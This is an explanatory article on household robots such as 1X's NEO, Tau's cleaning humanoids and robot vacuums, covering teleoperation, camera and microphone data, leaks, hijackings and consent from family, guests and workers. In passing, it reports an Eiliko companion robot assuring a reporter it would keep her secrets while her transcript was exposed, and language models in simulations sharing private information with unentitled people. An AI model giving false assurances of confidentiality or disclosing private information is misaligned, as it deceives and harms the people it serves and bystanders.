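# Household robots: privacy, consent, and knowing when to stop and ask for help

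## Household robots and the homes they work in

A household robot moves about or handles objects in a private home, among people who have not been trained to work with it. For two decades the term mostly meant robot vacuum cleaners, low machines that sweep floors and do not lift objects. Since late 2025, companies in the United States and China have also begun to sell or rent out humanoids for the home, which have a roughly human outline, with arms and hands or claws. Most of the makers intend them for laundry, dishes and general tidying.

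A household robot that handles objects needs cameras to work, and it can drop or spill whatever it picks up. When its software can't handle a task, a person in another building may take control of it. Its safety therefore depends on questions that barely arise with a vacuum cleaner: who sees what the cameras record, whether everyone in the room has agreed to that, and whether the robot can detect that it should stop and ask for help.

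### Delivered and announced

Robot vacuums are the only household robots with a long record as ordinary consumer goods, and even that business is precarious. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, according to the headlines on Fortune's *home robots* page, though its existing machines should keep working. A robot vacuum can keep working after its maker fails because it does its one job without human help. Most newer robots could not, because they rely on their makers' staff for much of what they do.

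The best known of the newer robots is NEO, from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. At launch, early access cost $20,000, with a $200 deposit and delivery in 2026, or customers could subscribe for $499 a month (Oitzman, 2025, *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*). 1X said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. The company's order page, *NEO*, lists only "basic autonomy" for early owners. For a chore NEO can't do on its own, the owner can schedule a teleoperation session, in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body remotely. According to Smartmania, a Czech technology site, 1X blocks cooking altogether at first.

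NEO performed poorly in early press trials. In one described by Smartmania, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold a single piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was steering it throughout. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that NEO did nothing autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. That test took place around the launch in October 2025, and 1X has released new software since.

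It is unclear whether NEO has reached any customer. In April 2026 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California, and claimed to have sold its whole first-year output, over 10,000 robots, in five days. Buyers had only put down a refundable $200, and under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* an order is only an offer, which the company accepts when it charges for the purchase. The first robots went to 1X's laboratory and its employees' homes, and some American customers were due to receive theirs before the end of the year. By late 2026 neither the company nor the press seems to have reported a delivery to a paying customer. 1X may have made one without publicity, but for now NEO belongs with the announced products.

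Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends remotely operated humanoid robots to clean customers' homes. It announced the service in July 2026 as an invitation-only pilot for 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. By early November it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises the account of a reporter who booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. An hour with one robot cost $30 when the reporter booked; Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment.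 The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

Accounts conflict on what Tau's robot can do unaided. It can manage stairs, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report that relays Reuters. Yet Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News in August that it did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum. In November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that it could vacuum and mop without human help. The software could have improved in three months, but the claim of unaided cleaning rests on a founder's word, while a customer saw the robot have trouble on the stairs.

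China has both a service that brings cleaning robots to people's homes and a robot that people can buy. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) describes three-hour cleanings that the robotics company X Square and the home-help platform 58.com provide in Beijing and Shenzhen for 149 yuan ($22). An engineer helps the robot into the apartment, and its software then uses camera images to choose areas to tidy. AFP calls such services largely a data-gathering exercise for the companies.

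PrimeBOT, by contrast, sells its Q1 and T1 robots outright, from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and delivered the first ones on 1 October 2026 in seven Chinese cities, according to the state-run Global Times. On 8 November the company announced that it had produced its 10,000th robot. This self-reported production figure doesn't show how many robots are in homes, since they are also intended for shops and schools. The Global Times does not mention either model doing housework, and it describes the products in this market as companions, assistants and service platforms.

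The number of humanoids in homes must be small. Barclays estimated that 15,000 humanoids were deployed worldwide in 2025, according to CBS News, with 90 percent in industrial settings. That leaves about 1,500 for every other use. Shipments have since grown. AgiBot, the largest supplier, shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026. One research firm put its share of the market at 44 percent, which implies that about 19,000 were shipped worldwide in those six months. How many of those went to households is unknown.

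### The kitchen table

An ordinary request to a household robot might come while two adults are talking privately in their kitchen. One of them tells the robot to clear the table, then returns to the conversation. On the table are a full glass jug and a weekly pill organiser with a lidded compartment for each day. A toddler and a dog are moving about the room, and there is also a guest who has never met the robot and has not agreed to anything.

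The instruction "clear the table" omits most of what the robot needs to know. "Clear" might mean wash, put away or throw out, depending on the object. The jug is heavy and breakable, and its contents will spill onto the floor if it tips. The organiser is very light and would survive a fall, but somebody relies on finding it where they left it, and the toddler must not get hold of it. An adult helper would see most of this at a glance and ask about the rest.

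### From request to movement

To act on that request, the robot first uses its sensors. NEO has two wide-angle cameras in its head, at about an adult's eye height. Another Greek report, ekriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*, says that Tau's robots combine cameras with depth sensors, which measure how far away surfaces are. Touch also matters when a hand grips glass, and *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes tactile sensing and force control in NEO's hands. Microphones pick up the spoken request. 1X claims that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it and respond only then. To make that distinction, software has to process speech meant for others, such as the two adults' conversation.

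A planner, often a language model, then turns the request and the scene into a series of steps. For the kitchen table, these might include "pick up the jug", "carry it to the counter" and "pick up the organiser". The planner has to take account of what each object is for. If it classes the pill organiser as clutter, the robot will throw the pills away even if every later part of the system works perfectly.

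Each step next goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers train these models largely on recordings of people performing tasks, often by teleoperation. NEO's VLA, called Redwood, controls walking and arm movements together. In January 2026, 1X introduced a different method for unfamiliar tasks, the 1X World Model, which generates a short video of how the task should look and then converts the video into movements. Smartmania reports that NEO has ironed a shirt and scrubbed a plate this way in demonstrations, but has trouble with pouring, and that five seconds of movement take twelve seconds to compute. A toddler can cross a kitchen in that time, so a plan that was safe when the computation began may be unsafe by the time the arm moves.

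The low-level controller sits below the VLA. It converts the intended movement into motor commands, typically hundreds of times a second, and keeps the robot upright. It is the fastest part of the chain and has the least information about the scene. It works with joint angles, speeds and forces, none of which represents medicine or a child. It can limit how hard the hand squeezes the jug, but the slower parts above it have to decide whether the jug should move at all while the toddler is underneath.

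A remote operator can replace one of these parts or several at once. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes its reporter's visit to a home where NEO was on trial. The robot walked through the dining room and kitchen on its own, while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands with a headset and two joysticks. For making beds and folding laundry, Tau uses what it calls kinematic guidance, in which a human pilot performs the motions and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. Someone watching a robot therefore cannot assume that a single person or program controls everything it does.

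The operator can apply human judgement about pills and toddlers, but depends on a network connection. Scholastic reports that NEO struggled with a refrigerator door when the Wi-Fi flickered, and that it might drop a cup even under a technician's control. 1X says that NEO's on-board computer runs its safety-critical functions without relying heavily on remote servers. This is sensible because a robot holding a full jug must keep its balance when the connection fails.

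### What a factory has and a home lacks

Most industrial robots work in cages that keep people out while the robot moves, so the software never has to recognise a person or tell a toddler from a dog. The tasks are also fixed, so engineers can test one movement on one part until they know how often it fails. The staff are adults whom the employer has chosen, trained and told where to stand.

Some manufacturers now want to remove the safety cage around their robots but keep a human operator on hand. In November, Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, announced AIR, a humanoid that shares the factory floor with workers. AIR starts every job under an operator's control and typically needs up to a month to learn it, and the operator remains available afterwards for anything new. For an earlier two-armed system, the company reports 98 percent reliability on a cable-handling task, against a customer's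 goal of 90 percent. This is a vendor's figure for a single repeated job, and it still means one failure in fifty. If a household robot were as reliable with each of ten objects on a table, and the failures were independent, it would fail with at least one object on nearly one table in five.

A household robot doesn't get a month of practice on one task with one set of objects. Makers prize homes for their variety. Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, argues that the shortage of training data for humanoids is easier to solve in the home than in the warehouse. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* quotes him wishing for "all the coffee cups in the world". He may well be right that homes help robots learn, but their variety also undermines any safeguard that depends on a kitchen looking the same from one day to the next.

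Households already adapt to their robots to some extent. Owners of robot vacuums pick cables off the floor, and a NEO owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter. These measures work for adults who know the machine and remember the rules. They don't help a toddler or a dog, who can't read a warning, or a guest, who has had no chance to learn the rules. Even the owners are at home to rest, cook and talk, and will not stay as attentive as factory staff who are paid to be.

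Experts' advice shows how much adapting would be necessary. Béchard's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, advising people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. In many kitchens that means leaving the room. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that a fallen humanoid may thrash about as it tries to get up, and that its grippers can pinch someone who tries to lift it. He would not want one "anywhere near a child or a baby". A guest who sees the robot fall may naturally hurry over to help and risk being hurt.

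Makers have addressed part of this problem. Tau has its remote operators watch the distance between robot and people, so human attention replaces the fence. 1X relies on a light, soft body and tendon-driven joints, which it says move safely around people. Robots for personal and domestic use also have their own safety standard, ISO 13482. A soft arm reduces the harm if it bumps into the toddler, but it doesn't protect the child from a pill organiser that the robot has put down within reach.

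## What the robot records and who can see it

By the time the robot reaches the kitchen table, its microphones have picked up part of the adults' conversation, and its cameras have recorded the toddler, the guest and the pill organiser. It needs to see most of this to clear the table safely. The household's privacy then depends on where the data go. The robot may use them for a second and discard them, or it may send them to the maker's servers, where contractors who label images may see them or they may be used to train a model. As the data are passed on, more people can see them and they become harder to get back.

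### Microphones and wake words

Most voice-controlled devices wait for a wake word or phrase, such as "Alexa", before they send any sound over the internet. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) worked out how an Amazon Echo smart speaker does this. The Echo's microphones are always on. A small speech-recognition model (less than 2 megabytes) runs on the speaker itself and gives incoming sound a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the wake word. The Echo treated any sound that scored above 0.57 as the wake word, or above 0.43 if it was playing music or in a call. It classed lower scores, down to 0.1, as near misses and uploaded nothing.

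When the Echo classified a sound as its wake word, its light came on and it began streaming audio to Amazon, starting about half a second before the sound. A larger model on Amazon's servers then checked the recording, and the stream stopped within a second or two if that model found no wake word. If the larger model also misidentified the sound, Amazon could receive ten seconds or more of a conversation that nobody had meant to share. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but the speaker would also miss the real wake word more often.

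The researchers played television shows, news and recorded speech to eleven smart speakers, 13 days of audio in all, to measure how often they woke by mistake. Microsoft's Cortana speaker did so about 200 times, an Echo listening for "Alexa" about 100 times, Google's speaker about 20 times and Apple's fewer than 10. Typical causes were similar-sounding phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "a city" for "Hey Siri". Microsoft's servers rejected almost all of Cortana's false activations, but for other wake words the servers accepted about half. Six hours of background noise without speech set off none of the speakers. In 24 hours of recordings from real dinner parties, the closest match to the kitchen, the errors ranged from none for "Echo" to ten for "Amazon".

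*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) found broadly similar rates with 134 hours of television. Averaged over all the shows, the most error-prone speakers woke by mistake about once every two and a half hours. Nearly every false activation sent audio to the cloud, and a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds. The team found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly. Most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeated runs, so a family could not learn which phrases to avoid.

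Both studies are from 2020, and manufacturers have had years to improve their detectors, so the exact rates are out of date. Users' understanding may not have improved as much. A 2025 review, *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices*, describes general confusion about when speakers record and what they capture.

NEO has four microphones and judges from context whether someone is addressing it. 1X does not mention a wake word. A wake-word detector only compares speech with one sound, but NEO's software has to interpret the conversation. This may all happen on board, but 1X doesn't seem to have published how often NEO wrongly concludes that someone is talking to it. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, also say that NEO remembers past conversations, so it might store a remark that it should have ignored.

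Calls for help make the problem harder. A person who has fallen may groan or shout the name of a relative in the next room, and a robot that waits for its own name would not respond. To be useful in an emergency, the robot has to listen all the time and react to faint or slurred speech. However, Dubois and colleagues found that unclear speech causes more false activations. Since someone could die if the robot misses a call, a designer would be right to accept many false alarms. These need not reduce privacy much if the robot analyses sound on board, discards it within seconds, and asks aloud whether anyone needs help before it contacts anybody. But an owner who mutes the microphones for a private conversation also switches off this protection.

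### Cameras, depth sensors and maps

Each of NEO's cameras has a resolution of 8.85 megapixels, according to 1X. A picture used to find a jug may also show the name on an envelope or the label on a box of tablets, from which a viewer can often guess the illness. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who formerly headed the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's office, describes data ranging from where a family keeps its dish soap to real-time video of its children. A robot that puts away laundry also sees inside drawers and wardrobes, which a fixed security camera rarely does.

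Depth sensors reveal less than ordinary cameras because they don't capture printed text. They still capture a person's outline and posture, so a depth image of a bathroom can show that someone is there and roughly what they are doing.

A robot that moves around the home combines its measurements into a floor map. Under iRobot's privacy policy, a Roomba may send the company its maps, room names, the objects it detects, its movements and details of the Wi-Fi network (Godwin, 2026, *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*). A vacuum without a camera can still send much of this. A room named "nursery" suggests a baby, and a year of cleaning times may show when the home is usually empty.

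Members of a household can use such records against each other. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) discusses home robots as a source of evidence for courts, and begins with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. NEO's app lets the owner monitor the robot remotely, so one partner could use it to watch the other.

### What leaves the robot

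Early smart speakers sent speech to a server largely because they lacked the computing power to interpret it. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, wake-word detection alone took about half of the processor's time. NEO has a far more powerful computer and could interpret much more on board, but Smartmania reports that it still sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete autonomous tasks. 1X says that it does not store these data, but owners cannot check this. NEO also has a 5G connection, so turning off the home Wi-Fi may not be enough to keep its data at home.

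Robots also send data for maintenance. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers a four-legged industrial robot whose service logs help engineers diagnose faults. The logs may contain images and sound unless the customer has disabled image logging. If a household robot kept similar logs, a report on a dropped jug might include a picture of the people in the kitchen.

An owner may not know that the robot is sending data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, September 2025) reported that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, and argues that this breaks European privacy law. A longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), locates the servers in China and says that the connections begin within seconds of start-up. The data included joint positions and battery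 level, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot security, also mentions recurrent audio capture. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company with a commercial interest in alarming findings, but the reports give specific measurements that other researchers can check. The audio is the most serious part, but even battery readings sent every five minutes for weeks would show when the household uses its robot.

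People who have nothing to do with running the robot can gain access to data on a company's servers. McGee warns that recordings owners think of as private may be subject to a subpoena or search warrant. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before NEO's launch, allows the company to disclose personal information to law enforcement and to transfer it in a sale or bankruptcy. The transfer clause matters in practice, because the maker of the Roomba has already filed for bankruptcy. The policy sets no fixed limit on how long 1X keeps information. 1X wrote it mainly for visitors to its website, and it does not mention video or sound from inside a home, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to a NEO owner's most sensitive data.

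### Labelling, training and deletion

Much of the training of household robots still depends on people labelling what recordings show. This work led to the best-known leak of images from a household robot. In 2020 iRobot collected pictures from the homes of testers and employees and shared them with data-labelling companies, including Scale AI. Gig workers in Venezuela then posted at least 15 of the images to social media groups where they discussed their work, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). One showed a child and another a woman on the toilet. The magazine first reported the leak in December 2022. The robots were development versions of the Roomba J7, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). Their users had agreed to send recordings to iRobot, though some later felt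 that the company had misled them.

iRobot itself had sent the images to the people who leaked them, so no hacker was involved. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that a security firm hired by the foundation examined another model, the Roomba i3, in 2022 and found no issues. An equally clean result for the J7 would not have protected the testers. Both iRobot and the labelling company said that the leak broke their contracts, but strangers had already seen the pictures by then.

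NEO's owners supply training data unless they opt out, which 1X says they can do at any time. 1X's Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 accepts a "social contract" under which the company needs their data to improve it (Road to VR, *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 2025). He said that the more an owner shares, the more useful NEO can be. 1X also says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build customer profiles.

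Opting out after a model has trained on a household's video has a limited effect. The company can delete the video, but training has already changed the model's internal values, and no one can easily pick out the changes that came from one home. McGee calls this "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who objects therefore needs to opt out before the robot starts work.

Recordings themselves are easier to remove. Schönherr and colleagues found that in 2020, Amazon and Google let customers delete individual voice recordings or choose to keep them for 3 or 18 months. Apple let customers delete all their recordings but not listen to them.

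### Takeovers and open servers

In May 2024, strangers took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in American homes. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, told ABC News in Australia that he heard fragments of a voice coming from his robot and saw in the app that a stranger was using its live camera and remote control (cited in Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners*, 2024). He moved the robot to the garage, worried that it might have filmed his children on their way to the shower. The same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, and five days later a third shouted racial slurs at its owners in El Paso, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The total number of hijacked robots is unknown.

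The cause is also in dispute. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other services, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). But security researchers had already told the company about significant flaws in its robots and their app, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). Reused passwords may explain the break-ins, but Ecovacs can't put all the blame on its customers after those warnings.

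A mistake on a manufacturer's servers can expose thousands of homes at once, whereas a stolen password usually exposes one account. In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. He could have watched live video and listened through the microphones, and the flaw also exposed the layouts of people's homes, according to OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). Azdoufal reported the flaw to DJI. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reproduces a post by another observer, who put the number at over 10,000 and confirmed on 11 February that DJI had fixed the flaw. It is unclear whether anyone with worse intentions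 found it before Azdoufal did.

In October 2026 Azdoufal disclosed a leak of far more intimate data from Eilik and Eiliko, small tabletop companions that hold conversations but do no housework. Their Chinese maker, Energize Lab, processed all speech on its servers, some of which did not require a login. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that Azdoufal counted about 8.3 million stored conversations, while TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) gives The Verge's figure of 13 million. Every night the company's software turned the conversations into household profiles with 24 categories of information. More than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children. One adult's entry recorded that she had trouble trusting her family and felt isolated. When a reporter asked an Eiliko whether it shared what it heard,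 the robot replied that it would keep her secrets, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. Energize Lab had not announced a fix when these reports appeared.

Walking robots have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), an audit of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, identified ten in its wireless setup, cloud services and hardware. One could reveal the home's Wi-Fi password, which might put every other device on the network at risk. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* finds that security differs greatly between makers, partly because they target different prices, and that experts widely treat Boston Dynamics' Spot, an industrial machine, as the benchmark. Companies that want to sell robots to families for a few thousand dollars will be under pressure to spend less on security.

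Unlike the hijacked vacuums, NEO is designed to be able to pick up a jug, and its owner can pilot it from anywhere through an app and a virtual-reality headset. Nobody seems to have hijacked a NEO, but an intruder who took over an account with remote piloting might be able to use the robot's hands as well as its cameras.

### What each safeguard leaves exposed

Processing data on the robot offers the broadest protection, because a company can't leak images or give them to the police if it never receives them. According to Godwin, the robot vacuum maker Matic processes data on the device, with some exceptions. For humanoids, the main obstacle may be commercial, since their makers want recordings from homes to train their models. Local processing also does little against an intruder who takes over the robot, and images still leave the robot when the owner views its cameras away from home or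 a remote operator takes control.

A robot could also record at lower resolution. A coarse image may be clear enough for walking around a table but too blurred for reading a letter on it, so the robot could record full detail only when its hand approaches an object. This compromise fails for the pill organiser, because the detail that shows whether a lid is open also shows the pills. Even coarse images reveal who is at home and what they are doing.

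Blurring protects people more than their belongings. 1X promises that its remote operators will see people blurred, according to Smartmania, although The Robot Report mentions only faces. Either way, objects such as letters and pill boxes stay visible. An acquaintance may still recognise a blurred guest by voice or clothing. The software also has to detect a face before it can blur it, and may miss one in a mirror or half hidden by a cupboard door. If the maker's servers do the blurring, the original image has already left the home. Blurring would have made the people in the leaked Roomba pictures harder to identify, but the pictures would still have been humiliating.

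Smartmania points out that a robot can't clean a bathroom that is a no-go zone. No-go zones also don't stop the robot from seeing or hearing into them from outside. From the hallway, its cameras may look through an open bedroom door, and its microphones may pick up voices through a closed one. A no-go zone would be useless for protecting a private conversation in the kitchen if the robot has to work there.

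A physical shutter is easy to understand, and a hacker can't open it remotely if it works only by hand. But a robot that navigates by camera can't work with the shutter closed. Yuri Ammosov, a lecturer at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, claims in *Предатель под диваном*, published by the Russian news site VSE42, that most robot vacuums report an error and stop cleaning if someone tapes over the lens. He gives no test data, but the claim is plausible. A shutter therefore suits a parked robot. It doesn't stop the robot from recording sound, and a switch that cuts off the microphones would also stop the robot from hearing a call for help.

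Indicator lights can tell people when to be careful, though they don't block any data. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that the Echo sent sound only while its light was on. Other speakers' network traffic fitted the same pattern, except that Xiaomi's seemed to upload near misses with its light off. NEO's illuminated ear rings change colour when a remote operator connects, but a guest who has never seen the robot would not know what the colours mean. 1X does not describe any signal for the sensor data that NEO uploads while it works alone.

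Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from a later break-in, subpoena or bankruptcy. If Energize Lab had deleted conversations and profiles after a day, Azdoufal would have found thousands of conversations instead of millions. Quick deletion would not have helped Swenson, whose intruder was watching live, or the Roomba testers, whose pictures the labellers had already copied. A company that deletes everything quickly may also lose the recording that shows why its robot dropped a jug next to a child.

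## Consent from owners, family, guests and workers

Most of these safeguards work only if someone chooses to use them, and that person is usually whoever bought the robot. In the kitchen example, one of the two adults bought it by clicking through an order page months ago. Her partner, the toddler, the guest and the Thursday cleaner never agreed to anything, but the robot records them as closely as it records her.

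Researchers noticed the problem long before humanoids went on sale. In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) found security flaws in three consumer robots. They advised designers to ask which people and animals, besides the intended users, would be near the robot.

### What valid consent requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. This is a sensible test even where the GDPR doesn't apply. People need to know what the robot records and who receives it. They should be able to agree to one use, such as clearing the table, without agreeing to another, such as training a model. They must also be able to refuse without losing something they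 can't reasonably give up.

The buyer comes closest to meeting these conditions because she chose the robot and can opt out of training. But she may not be well informed, because 1X does not seem to have published a privacy notice for NEO itself. Its website policy lists a right to withdraw consent, depending on where the customer lives. 1X may also limit her choices if a request would impair its ability to provide a service she asked for. *Good Luck Opting Out*, a report by the American privacy organisation EPIC, lists obstacles to opting out across many companies, including confusing language, forced log-ins and pre-ticked boxes.

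The buyer's partner may know just as much about the robot but has less freedom to refuse, since objecting could mean a quarrel or moving out. If the account is in the buyer's name, the partner also can't withdraw any permission without the buyer's help.

A teenager can understand a clear explanation, but the parents decide whether the robot stays. Their interests may also differ from the teenager's, because a robot that remembers conversations could tell them who visited while they were out. A toddler can't consent, so a parent has to give permission instead. But a parent who wants a more useful robot is not a neutral judge of whether to let the child's image be used to train it.

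A guest's consent meets almost none of the conditions. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that people may not know whether they are dealing with a remote operator or the robot's own software. A sign on the front door would help somewhat, but a guest who has already made the trip can refuse only by going home. After the visit, she has no account through which to request deletion of her data and may not know which company to contact.

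For the cleaner, refusing could mean losing a day's wages. European data protection authorities consider an employee's consent unlikely to be freely given for this reason. The cleaner also has a particular reason to refuse, because if a maker trained its robots on video of her at work, she would be helping to build a machine that competes with her. 1X has not said that it uses video of workers this way, but a cleaner would be right to ask whether it does.

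A person with dementia may understand the robot in the morning and forget by the afternoon that it has cameras. Agreement given early in the illness becomes less meaningful as memory fails. A relative with legal authority may be able to decide, but the person can still show that the robot is unwelcome, for example by turning away from it or covering its face. A decent arrangement would treat such signs as a refusal, even if the paperwork is in order. (Refusing medicine raises further problems, which belong with medication.)

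One purchaser's click therefore gives reasonably good consent for the purchaser and very little for anyone else. The people most exposed to the robot often have the least power to refuse it. One survey of American adults, four-fifths of them parents, found more concern about the risks to guests and children, who may be less aware of what the robot means for their privacy. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey and reports interviews with 19 Americans, held in March and April 2024, about a robot with the combined features of five products on Amazon. The participants believed that the robot was real. When a child would be using it, they wanted complete control over the data and preferred the robot to ask permission every time it used the child's data. The study interviewed only adults, who were imagining life with the robot. In a home with a toddler, asking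 every time would mean a stream of prompts that parents would soon approve without reading. A standing ban on training with the child's data would protect the child better.

### A conversation in the kitchen

If a private conversation at the table is about the buyer's sister, who has just learned that she is seriously ill, she would have reason to object to the robot listening even if everyone in the room consented.

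Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, explains why. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) stresses that neither secrecy nor informed consent is enough to maintain privacy in this sense. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists the five things that describe a flow: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on. In the kitchen, the data are the sister's diagnosis, the sender is the buyer and the recipient is her partner. The transmission principle is that the couple talk in confidence.

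Whether the robot changes this flow depends on what it does with the remark. If its software processes the words for a second to determine that nobody is addressing it, then discards them, the diagnosis reaches no one else. If it uploads the recording for training, the maker becomes a new recipient with its own purpose. If it stores the remark and repeats it to the guest next week, the sister loses control of her news even though no company has gained anything. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) separates the risk that a robot collects information about bystanders from the risk that bystanders learn something about its user. Consent forms usually deal with collection, so they do little to stop a robot from repeating what it has heard.

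People's privacy preferences seem to vary with context. Apthorpe and colleagues found that what users consider acceptable for smart-home data depends on who receives it and the stated purpose, according to *PerceptFence* (2026). *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) studied 149 people and found that the camera resolution they preferred changed with how close the robot was. A single privacy setting chosen at purchase can't reflect these differences. Many people are also uneasy about constant listening. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) cites a 2019 survey in which fewer than half of respondents said they would be comfortable with an always-listening device recording in their private spaces.

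NEO converses through a built-in language model, and it is doubtful that such models can follow these norms reliably. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), language models played two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The models shared the information with people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also with people who were not entitled to it. These were text simulations, and a robot could add stricter controls. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, tests the problem more directly. A robot fails if it tells a delivery person about the residents, or tells one resident a secret that another is keeping from them, but it must still let in a friend the residents expect.

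Contextual integrity has a weakness here because it relies on established norms, and there are none yet for a humanoid robot in the kitchen. If companies sell enough robots that upload conversations, people may come to expect it, and the practice might then seem acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum addresses this by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting. Couples need to be able to discuss a sister's illness at home, and uploading that conversation doesn't help them do it.

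The theory also doesn't cover a harm that involves no flow of data. Ryan Calo (2012), a law professor, argues in *Robots and Privacy* that robots affect privacy through direct surveillance, access to places once closed to observers, and their social meaning. People tend to react to a humanlike machine as if someone were present, so the couple might stop talking when the robot walks in, even if it records nothing.

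### The bargain with early buyers

Under Børnich's "social contract", early buyers are expected to supply training data, but Road to VR reports that he lets owners decide how much they share and calls 1X a helpful "big sister" rather than a watchful Big Brother. 1X also promises that the robot works even if an owner shares no data, according to Smartmania. However, The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask everyone who pre-orders to agree to let human operators look into their home so that the company can collect training data.

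These accounts may describe different permissions. An owner might let an operator see the kitchen for an hour to finish a chore but refuse to let 1X train on the recording. 1X should say whether owners can allow one without the other. If they can't, an owner who refuses training also loses the operator's help that NEO needs for harder chores, and the promise that the robot works without sharing is much weaker.

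There is a good case for the bargain. Robots need experience of real homes to become useful and safe, and early buyers are adults who can spend their money elsewhere. People have also accepted similar trades before. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025), Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at The Bot Company, says Airbnb and Uber became popular despite privacy concerns because they were convenient, cheap and new. If today's buyers help produce a robot that can safely assist frail people in ten years, many others will benefit.

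Public opinion is less favourable than Vogt's examples suggest, though the evidence is thin. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from their "in-home data". Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. Only 48 were happy to let NEO train in their home. The respondents were self-selected, and TechRadar asked only about their own data, not their visitors'.

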